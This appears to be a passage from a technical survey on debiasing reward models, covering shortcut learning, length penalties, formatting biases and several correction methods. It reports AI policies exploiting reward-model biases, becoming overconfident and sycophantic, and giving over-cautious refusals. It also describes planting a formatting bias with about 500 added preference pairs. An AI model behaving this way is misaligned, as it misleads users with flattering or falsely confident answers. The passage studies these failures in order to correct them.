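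The worst group's margin rose at each of the 32 possible steps from one set to a larger one. Of the 512 resulting changes in group accuracy, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when Alavi removed a helpful shortcut but left a misleading one in place.

Alavi's results contradicted the prediction that once every shortcut that misleads in a group has been removed, removing another should leave the group unchanged. Such groups lost 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes this to pictures in which the network misidentifies the animal and had relied on a helpful shortcut to answer correctly. The simple form of the rule covers only examples where the content leads the network to the right answer, and a network often can't tell a blurry cat from a dog. Reward models should show the same effect, since they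 also misjudge content.

Alavi then doubled the number of shortcuts to eight and removed four of them. In the groups where only the other four were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of the fifteen groups got significantly worse and none improved, so learning to ignore four shortcuts did not help the networks ignore the others.

The experiment also showed that changing one feature and counting how many predictions change can miss shortcuts. With eight shortcuts that mostly agreed, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, this test detected no shortcuts at all. Measuring how far the score moved detected all eight in every run. So if stripping the formatting from responses barely changes a reward model's rankings, a developer can't conclude that formatting has little weight in its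 scores.

### Photographs

Content was a weak signal in the CIFAR-10 task, but it is much stronger in Alavi's next test, which pastes real bird photographs onto land or water scenes and adds a faint watermark. The background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matches it 90% of the time. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could already recognise birds well.

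| Group | Nothing removed | One shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only watermark misleads | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Only background misleads | 91.9% | 86.2% (watermark removed) |
| Worst group | 66.5% | 93.4% or 85.8% (watermark removed) |

Removing either shortcut again lowers performance by four to six points in the group where the other shortcut misleads, but it raises the worst group by 19 to 27 points. With both shortcuts removed, the worst group reaches 98.2%. How much the effect matters in practice depends heavily on how clear the content is.

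Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated some of the earlier comparisons with three runs each. Alavi used validation labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training *Just Train Twice* and group DRO. Group DRO also used labels for both shortcuts on the training data.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% |
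| *Just Train Twice* | 91.0% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 88.2% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Edits for both | 96.8% | 95.2% | 97.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to biased models. *Just Train Twice* used an ordinary network stopped after one epoch, and it seems to have removed only the background shortcut. When the object is misleading, accuracy is almost the same whether or not the background is too, and the group that used to benefit from a helpful background lost 12.6 points. Results varied by more than four points between runs, so the close match is partly luck.

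The last row depends on perfect edits, which were possible because the images consist of separate layers. When Alavi used generative models to find and edit the shortcuts, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for the perfect edits. The generated edits rarely damaged the car but often failed to change the background.

### From edits to bias-only models

Part of the theory also applies to a bias-only model, even though such a model doesn't edit anything, because the algebra is the same. The Bradley–Terry loss with a linear reward is the logistic loss in Alavi's theorem. Randomising length, giving the 700 aligned and 300 conflicting pairs equal total weight, and adding a frozen helper with a calibrated 70% confidence all leave the main reward model with weights of 0.619, 0 and 1.099. So when cues are independent, the margins in the running example and the condition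 for when one removal is enough hold for all three methods.

The guarantee for the worst group needs more care, because an edit can only bring a weight down to zero, while a helper can push it below. In general, the lowest margin is the content weight minus the *absolute* values of the other weights. A helper that gives the longer response 90% leaves a length weight of −1.350, and the lowest margin drops to

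0.619 − 1.350 − 1.099 = −1.830

That is worse than the −1.327 of ordinary training. The break-even point is a helper probability of 84.5%, where the length weight has its original size but the opposite sign. Too many copies of the conflicting pairs have the same effect. An underconfident helper leaves some length weight, and the 114 vulnerable pairs remain correctly ranked as long as that weight stays above 0.480.

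A helper that picks up content reduces the same margin. In the version with clearer content, removing length leaves a lowest margin of 0.29. If the helper also supplies more than about a fifth of the content weight (0.29 out of 1.386), formatting outweighs the remaining content.

Edits and helpers also give different results when the shortcuts are correlated. In the correlated version of the running example, a frozen length helper pushes the length weight to −0.357 but leaves the formatting weight at 0.896, as in ordinary training. Randomising length brings its weight to zero, but formatting alone then predicts the wins that both shortcuts used to predict. The formatting weight rises to log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099, so here the main reward model actually relies more on formatting than before.

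Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, report image results that suggest this kind of sharing. They trained networks on photographs with their natural backgrounds, with added watermarks, or with both, then tested them on images with shuffled backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained with only backgrounds did worst, those trained with only watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the watermark reduced the networks' reliance on the background. They warn that removing a weak shortcut may therefore make a model rely more on a stronger one.

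The claim that a large reward model would follow the margin rule is an inference, since neither Li and colleagues nor Alavi tested one. On real pairs, accuracy would probably shift gradually instead of jumping when a margin changes sign. However, the *Just Train Twice* result on UrbanCars is evidence that the rule can describe a neural network debiased with another model's mistakes.

Alavi ran one experiment with bias-only models in product-of-experts training, on language inference. Using a bias-only model built on hand-made features for the shared-words shortcut raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 69.8%, more than any edit-based method did. Using a general-purpose weak model instead raised it only to 59.8%. The experiment also tested rewrites that changed surface features such as style, names or negation but kept the label the same. The debiased model changed its answer on 11.8% of these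 rewrites when trained with the hand-made features and 12.6% when trained with the weak model, compared with 10.9% after ordinary training. These increases could mean that the debiased models relied more on other shortcuts, but both were also slightly less accurate on ordinary data, which could also explain the increases.

For preference data, a rough calculation suggests that once length is removed, content is slightly weaker than formatting alone. Markdown has log-odds of 0.98 in MultiPref. Wang and colleagues' reward model ranked 70.6% of style-matched pairs correctly, which gives log-odds of 0.88 for content. These figures come from different datasets, so content could just as easily be stronger than formatting. But the condition requires content to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined, including flattery, a confident tone and any that nobody has measured.

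## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The margin rule predicts how a reward model ranks a fixed set of examples. A policy trained on the reward model's scores writes new answers, which may differ from those examples in untested ways. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, studies what happens to the policy when a developer removes one bias from the reward. In their main experiment, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter, as intended. The policy also got more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers.

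### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Lamparth and colleagues trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which stayed fixed, minus a penalty:

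reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer has to score four points higher to offset the added length penalty. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

To measure confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, to check general ability. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

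| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Right answer gets higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

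The last row shows how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 50% would mean that stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The fall in this figure matters because rescaling the confidence figures could not reverse it. The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on every measure of confidence and accuracy, which suggests that the penalty, not the reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

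Most of the added overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8, and higher confidence accounts for only 4 of the 19 extra points. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, far wider than 1,000 questions alone would produce, so the four runs must have differed a lot. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

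At λ = 8, the calibration error is 41 points, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 43. Calibration error can't be smaller than that gap if both come from the same answers, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps some answers contained no readable probability but were still counted as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalised policies refused or abstained more often, so part of the accuracy loss could reflect how the policies handled the question format.

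### Why confidence might rise

Earlier work found that language models tend to write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. *One Bias After Another* found that this bias towards overconfidence persists in high-quality reward models. A length penalty discourages qualifications, and the reward model does not offset this effect.

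But they did not test whether the reward model scored these policies' answers higher for expressing confidence. A simpler possible explanation is that qualifications take up tokens, so the penalty rewards the policy for deleting them even if the reward model's scores don't depend on confidence. Neither explanation accounts for why a policy trained to write shorter chat answers should get worse at trivia questions, whose answers take only a few words.

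The forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl* raises a similar doubt about reasoning models. Even if a trait correlates with length in one test, a length penalty in a different setting may not change it. The post also reports that a length penalty made models' written reasoning more faithful, while an earlier paper found the opposite. The side effects of length penalties may therefore depend heavily on the model and the test.

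Other experiments provide some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals. The study gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty, so it can't show that the penalty caused them.

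### A correction estimated on other answers

In this experiment, the developers chose the size of the penalty. Many published corrections instead estimate how strongly the reward model depends on a feature and then remove that much. They make the estimate on a fixed set of responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. Their measure of dependence is linear reliance:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r]

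Here Φ is the list of a response's features, such as its length and its confidence, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over the test responses. The entries of g are the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the score on all the features at once. The standard correction subtracts the part that belongs to feature i:

corrected reward = r − gᵢ × φᵢ

Because the regression includes every listed feature, it can separate length from features that accompany it, which a length-only helper can't do.

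After this correction, the reward's linear reliance on length is exactly zero on the test responses, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged. Neither result necessarily holds for the policy's answers. If the reward flattens at greater lengths, as in the FiMi-RM curve, a slope estimated on short responses would be too steep for a policy that writes 300-token answers. The correction would then penalise the policy for length that the reward model had hardly rewarded.

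Lamparth and colleagues built a simulation in which the reward depends on length plus the square of length, measured in standard units. When the test responses have an average length of 0, the estimated reliance on length is 1.0. When they are 1.5 units shorter on average, the estimate is −1.4, so subtracting it *adds* a reward for length. With the same reward model and starting policy, the correction using the first estimate lowered the true reward by 0.10, and the correction using the second raised it by 0.14.

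### One correction, five outcomes

Even a perfect estimate of the bias doesn't determine how training will change the policy, because features that are correlated in the policy's answers change together during training. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, all in standard units, and people value only quality. The correction removes length and leaves confidence + quality.

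Suppose also that the starting policy's answers average zero on each feature, and that the penalty for drifting from that policy has a strength of 1. If the features are normally distributed, the trained policy's average on a feature is the sum of the reward's weights, each multiplied by the correlation in the starting policy's answers between that feature and the one the weight applies to. When the reward includes length, training therefore also raises features that correlate positively with length and lowers those that correlate negatively with it, and the correction reverses both effects.

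Lamparth and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether the true reward rises or falls and whether the policy's average on any other spurious feature changes. The table adapts an example from their proofs. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated throughout, and the arrows show averages before and after the correction.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality |
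|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

In the substitution row, longer answers are less confident and slightly better. Rewarding length had lowered confidence to 0.5 and raised quality to 1.2. Removing length from the reward returns both to 1, so the policy becomes more confident and its answers get worse. Average length falls by exactly one unit in every row, so a developer who tracked only length would consider all five corrections successful.

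In this example, the reward's weight on confidence is 1 both before and after the length penalty is added, and confidence rises only because the policy is no longer rewarded for long, cautious answers. The paper describes substitution as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another, which happens more literally when the training code divides rewards by their spread, as is common. In the running example, if the three cues vary independently and equally, removing the length weight of 0.847 reduces the spread of the scores by 17%. After rescaling, formatting and content each count for 20% more than before.

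The definition of substitution is also broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It covers any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, as long as the true reward doesn't rise. In the published proof, length and the second feature are positively correlated, so removing length from the reward reduces both biases. This still counts as harmful substitution because quality falls. The GRPO experiment fits the ordinary meaning better because confidence rose by four points. TriviaQA accuracy is the proxy for the true reward in that experiment, and the rise in confidence distinguishes substitution from overcorrection.

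### What benchmark scores leave open

The impossibility theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that scores on a fixed test set cannot always distinguish these outcomes. The proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the features, the drift penalty and the test responses the same. Four starting policies lead to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, much as in the table's first four rows. Every score computed from the test responses is identical in all four cases, including ranking accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test response.

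The theorem proves that such cases exist, but benchmark scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which found a rank correlation of 0.75 between RewardBench accuracy and outcomes when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* said that the different outcomes "produce identical observables"; the current one says that they *can*, which is what the theorem proves.

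The proof also requires that the test responses not come from the starting policy. If they do, and the strength β of the drift penalty is known, a developer can weight each response by e^(reward / β) to estimate how the trained policy will behave. The estimate is poor if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Like the table, the theorem describes single-turn conversations and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, which 600 steps of training may not achieve.

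A matching positive theorem gives sufficient conditions for a developer to identify the outcome. The developer needs answers from two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, along with the true reward of those answers and a list of the spurious features. The rewards and features must be bounded, no feature may be redundant given the others, and each feature must be able to vary while the others stay fixed.

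The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes, but they are hard to obtain. Nobody has the true reward for open questions, so developers need a substitute such as factual accuracy. Measured averages vary by chance, so developers also need to allow a margin, and false alarms become more likely as the list of features grows. With ten independent features that haven't changed and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The test also can't detect changes in features missing from the list, or changes that leave a feature's average the same.

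### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. The first is Huang and colleagues' method, which fits a curve to the scores and subtracts it. The second is the probe from *One Bias After Another*, which finds the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes that direction before scoring. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers written by a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

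On AlpacaEval prompts, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, but choosing the best of 64 answers only involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected choices over the uncorrected ones.

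| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, probe | Correlation, curve | Win rate, probe | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
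| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

All three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones after the curve correction. An invented example shows how this can happen. One prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens that both score 3. Length makes no difference within each prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. After that trend is subtracted, the shorter answer to each prompt scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one.

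On the GSM8K maths problems, the curve had the opposite effect. The average strength of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.020 to 0.117 for the four newer reward models, and all four now favoured longer answers. This may be because harder problems get longer answers with lower scores. The pooled trend would then slope downwards, and removing it would reward length. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen Institute model and changed by less than one point with the others. The probe left almost no within-prompt correlation on these problems, perhaps because it compares responses to the same prompt.

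This is good evidence that a correction can pass a pooled test and still fail where selection takes place. The practical harm was small, since the curve's win rates were all within two points of 50%. The experiment used the curve's default strength, although Huang and colleagues let developers adjust it for each set of prompts. It also didn't measure confidence, flattery or any other feature, so it can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection. Three of the five authors also helped develop the probe, which did better than the curve on most models.

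### Length and flattery

Substitution like that in the table can occur only if other spurious features vary with length. To look for such a link, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault.

After adjusting for model and prompt, answers that a language-model judge labelled as endorsing the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't endorse the poster (95% interval 109 to 140). The models also gave bare verdicts in a separate query, and verdicts in the poster's favour had no clear link with the length of the written answers. This would be expected if length is related to the content of an answer and not to the model's underlying opinion, but the judge's labels agreed with the verdicts only 72% of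 the time.

A length penalty could make a model more sycophantic, because endorsements tend to be short. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often policies abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. The share was 58% without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. The test had limited power to detect the effect, because giving in to a challenge differs from endorsing someone's behaviour and the starting model already gave in 65% of the time. Verbosity and sycophancy can also increase together. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, in which a policy that learned to exploit either one also showed more of the other.

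### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success by their standard. In five of the works, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the curve and the probe, the evidence comes from the new tests above. Twelve others measured an improvement in policy outputs but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on policy outputs. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence.

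The standard is demanding, and a method that fails to meet it hasn't necessarily shifted the bias elsewhere. It still applies to the bias-only methods described earlier. Shen and colleagues compared policies trained with and without their product-of-experts reward model by win rate and answer length. Those measures can show an improvement but can't rule out a rise in confidence or flattery. The evaluation of FiMi-RM has the same limitation. Its reward model shortened one policy's answers by 31%, compared with a 17% reduction between λ = 0 and λ = 8 in the GRPO experiment.

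### Testing a bias-only method the same way

The GRPO experiment is only indirect evidence about debiasing with a bias-only model. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, which leaves the reward model's preference for confident answers unchanged. Training with a bias-only model changes what the main reward model learns, so it could strengthen or weaken that preference, particularly if the bias-only model reads the full text and learns some of the same preference.

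The size of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, and the harm was uncertain. At λ = 8, where the harm was clear, answers averaged 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The strong penalty may have rewarded brevity, as an overconfident length helper does, whereas a calibrated helper is meant to be neutral about length. The comparison with the starting model is imperfect because training capped answers at 256 tokens, which limited how long the unpenalised policy's answers could become.

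The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Other ways of shortening answers may have different side effects. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, with the stated aim of making models concise without weakening their ability to solve tasks. Preserving that ability wouldn't rule out overconfidence, since MMLU accuracy held steady in this experiment while the policy became overconfident.

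A matching test would train the main reward model on the same pairs with and without a frozen length-only helper. Each version would then be used to train policies from at least two starting models, with several seeds. A third group of policies would use the ordinary reward model with a direct length penalty, tuned so that their answers had the same average length as those of the debiased group. If confidence rose equally in the debiased and penalty groups, the shorter answers would be the likely cause. If it rose only in the penalty group, the bias-only method would have avoided the side effect.

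For each policy, the researchers would measure length, formatting, stated confidence, flattery and refusals, and check factual accuracy against known answers. They would also report the spread of each reward model's scores, because a narrower spread has the same effect on the policy as a stronger drift penalty. They could also add a check that was missing from the GRPO experiment by comparing answers to the same prompt, with length held constant, to see whether the reward model scores confident ones higher after debiasing than before.

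They could test for overcorrection by repeating the training with the helper's log-odds multiplied by fractions between 0 and 1. Lamparth and colleagues propose a similar sweep for corrections that subtract a feature. If the full correction lowers the true reward but a partial one raises it, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers it, length probably carried information about quality that the policy needed.

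## Correcting several named biases at once

In the running example, a calibrated length-only model removes the length bias but leaves the main reward model ranking pairs by formatting. Adding a formatting detector would fix that. Recent methods correct for up to seven named features, mostly by changing the reward model directly instead of training a separate biased model. More detectors help, but the corrections can interfere with each other and only cover features that someone has named.

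### What a format-only model would count

A format-only model is a bias-only model whose input is a handful of counts, such as list items, bold passages, emojis and exclamation marks.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such features appear in chosen and rejected responses. The table covers about 50,000 votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site and about 170,000 judgments by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The accuracy columns, calculated from these rates, show how often a rule would be right if it picked the response with the feature and guessed when both or neither had it. This accuracy equals 50% plus half of the chosen rate minus the rejected rate, that is, 50% + (chosen − rejected)/2.

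| Feature | People, chosen | People, rejected | Accuracy | GPT-4, chosen | GPT-4, rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 51.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% | 63.0% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 53.6% | 61.7% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 50.3% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 51.4% | 23.3% | 21.8% | 50.8% |

These rules barely beat guessing at predicting people's votes, mainly because the two responses in most pairs don't differ in the feature. If the use of bold in one response were independent of its use in the other, people would choose the response with bold in 63% of the pairs where only one used it. A developer should therefore test a format-only model on pairs that differ in format, since its accuracy across all pairs can be close to 50% even when it has learned a real shortcut.

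These rates don't separate formatting from quality, because the models that use the most bold text may also write the best answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test. For each feature, they took 200 responses that had it, removed it, and recorded how often a judge preferred the original. An unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. FsfairX and OffsetBias are public reward models.

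| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

FsfairX strongly favours bold text but penalises emojis, so a format-only model needs a separate weight for each feature, some of them negative.

OffsetBias is FsfairX after further training on data meant to remove several other biases. Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between its scores and length. Its preference for bold text is weaker than that of FsfairX, but its preference for lists is much stronger. This resembles the UrbanCars results, where removing one shortcut made a classifier do worse on another. The training also taught the model new content, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training strengthened the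 preference for lists.

### A few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested how little data it takes to create a formatting bias. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained the feature they were testing, either bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature and the two were otherwise the same, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B.

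| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs. Only the formatting can explain the label in these pairs, and the rest of the data contains no counterexamples, so the loss keeps falling as the weight on the formatting feature grows. The model learns such a shortcut more slowly when it is rare, but rarity doesn't limit how strong the shortcut eventually becomes.

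A format-only model would be right on all of the added pairs. If it were used as a frozen helper and were confident about those pairs, the main reward model would have little to learn from them. But the helper's accuracy on the whole dataset would be only about 50.4%, so a developer who judged it by that figure would probably discard it.

### One helper for several counts

In earlier calculations, separate helpers for correlated features overcorrected, while one helper that received all of them learned the right weights. A single helper is therefore the better design for product-of-experts training.

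However, a single helper works badly for grouping. In the running example, its formatting weight of 1.099 exceeds its length weight of 0.847, so it ranks every pair by formatting. It gets 750 pairs right and 250 wrong, as a helper without access to length would. Giving these two groups equal weight removes the formatting bias, but the longer response still wins 70% of the time in each group. The main reward model therefore keeps its full length weight and ranks by length, even though length was one of the helper's inputs.

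Grouping fails here because it uses the helper's ranking but discards its confidence. Weighting each pair by the inverse of the probability the helper assigns to the chosen response would remove both biases if the helper is calibrated. Another solution is to form a group for every combination of features, but seven yes-or-no features already produce 128 groups, many of them nearly empty.

### Penalising what a predictor can recover

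DIR, the method that Li and colleagues compared with product-of-experts training, also trains a second model. Unlike a bias-only model, which predicts the preference label from the shortcut, this one predicts the shortcut from the reward model's internal state. DIR penalises the reward model if the prediction succeeds.

For length, the attribute b of a pair is 1 if the chosen response is longer and 0 otherwise. The reward model turns each response into a vector, its last hidden state, from which it computes the score. The predictor is a small two-layer network that receives the difference between the two vectors, Δh, and outputs a probability q for each value of b. Training alternates between two steps:

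1. Update the predictor so that it identifies b as well as possible.
2. Update the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times a penalty.

penalty = average of log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)

The first average uses each pair's own attribute. The second uses the attributes of all pairs in the batch, so it shows how well the predictor would do if somebody had shuffled the attributes. Suppose that b is 1 in half of the pairs and the predictor always gives the correct value a probability of 90%. The first average is −0.105 and the second is −1.204, so the penalty is 1.10. If Δh reveals nothing about length, the predictor can only answer 50%, and the penalty is zero. (The published loss has a minus sign in front of this penalty, which would reward the model for keeping the information. That is presumably a misprint.)

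With a good enough predictor, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between Δh and b. Mutual information also measures nonlinear dependence, which a correlation penalty can miss. However, DIR needs the value of b for every training pair, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing bias labels. Li and colleagues had these values because they computed length directly and planted the other biases themselves.

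The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468 at λ = 1. At λ = 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on Hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy ones. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped significantly, which Li and colleagues call over-correction.

The DIR experiments on formatting bias used data adapted from Zhang and colleagues, in which 0.7% of pairs favoured bold text and 1.4% favoured lists. An ordinary reward model scored the bold version of a response higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

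The sycophancy experiment added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in a share of the training pairs, then measured accuracy with the phrase attached to the rejected response. When 40% of pairs had the phrase, 70% of them in the chosen response, DIR raised accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%. When the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and so carried no information about the label, DIR still raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.1%. Accuracy on the unaltered test pairs also rose, from 87.0% to 89.8%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than removing a learned shortcut, perhaps a general benefit of the extra penalty.

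### Two penalties at once

Li and colleagues then corrected length and sycophancy together, using one predictor for each. The table shows accuracy when the rejected response contains the phrase, and the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench. A dash means they did not report the figure.

| Training | Accuracy, phrase in 40% of pairs | Length correlation | Accuracy, phrase in 80% of pairs | Length correlation |
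|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.481 | 79.7% | 0.467 |
| Length penalty | – | 0.424 | – | 0.408 |
| Sycophancy penalty | 88.6% | – | 86.2% | – |
| Both penalties | 84.4% | 0.445 | 85.1% | 0.424 |

Each correction is weaker in combination than alone. In the 40% setting, adding the length penalty cancelled 4.2 of the 6.0 points gained on sycophancy, and length correlation dropped by about a third less than with the length penalty alone. In the 80% setting, the loss on sycophancy was only 1.1 points. Li and colleagues describe this as a controlled trade-off, and both biases stayed below their level after ordinary training.

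The model with both penalties also had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, at 70.0% in the 40% setting, compared with 68.4% for the length penalty alone. The sycophancy penalty was not tested alone on that benchmark, so the gain may not come from combining the two penalties. Training with a single predictor took 67 minutes instead of 50.

### Resetting neurons at inference time

The other methods in this section correct a reward model after its original training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, which targets five features: characters, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and overlap (the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt).

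CIRM runs the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and records the output of every neuron. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose output correlates most strongly with that feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the outputs of these neurons with their median values from the 500 examples. The features can then affect the score only through other neurons. CIRM tunes the number of neurons to reset for each feature using accuracy on the same examples, so it needs some preference labels.

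The study tested CIRM on FsfairX and on GRM, a smaller reward model. It also tested a length penalty and the length curve of Huang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where style favors the correct response, and its Hard pairs, where style favors the incorrect one.

| Correction | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.68% | 45.68% | 88.43% | 49.82% |
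| Length penalty | 84.00% | 51.25% | 82.39% | 59.55% |
| Length curve | 69.52% | 66.96% | 59.64% | 80.07% |
| CIRM | 86.18% | 47.59% | 88.95% | 49.04% |

The study's main claim, that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off between the two kinds of pair, holds mostly because CIRM changes so little of each model. It reset about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million neurons and about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million, and FsfairX got slightly worse on Hard pairs.

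Correcting five features together also lowered accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the chosen response had fewer paragraphs, from 90.68% to 89.61% for GRM and from 75.63% to 74.91% for FsfairX, although paragraph count was one of the five targets. The study suggests that the corrections for different features may interact. This is plausible because longer answers usually have more paragraphs, and many neurons probably respond to both length and paragraph count.

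CIRM looks better when the corrected reward model labels training data for a policy. With GRM as the reward model, CIRM raised a Llama 3 8B policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.53% to 41.89%, and its win rate without length control from 47.47% to 50.13%. A length penalty raised the length-controlled rate more, to 44.49%, but lowered the rate without length control to 40.18%.

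### Choosing corrections for each dataset

Which bias matters most depends on the responses a reward model scores. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore prepares a correction for each of seven attributes and chooses among them for every new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

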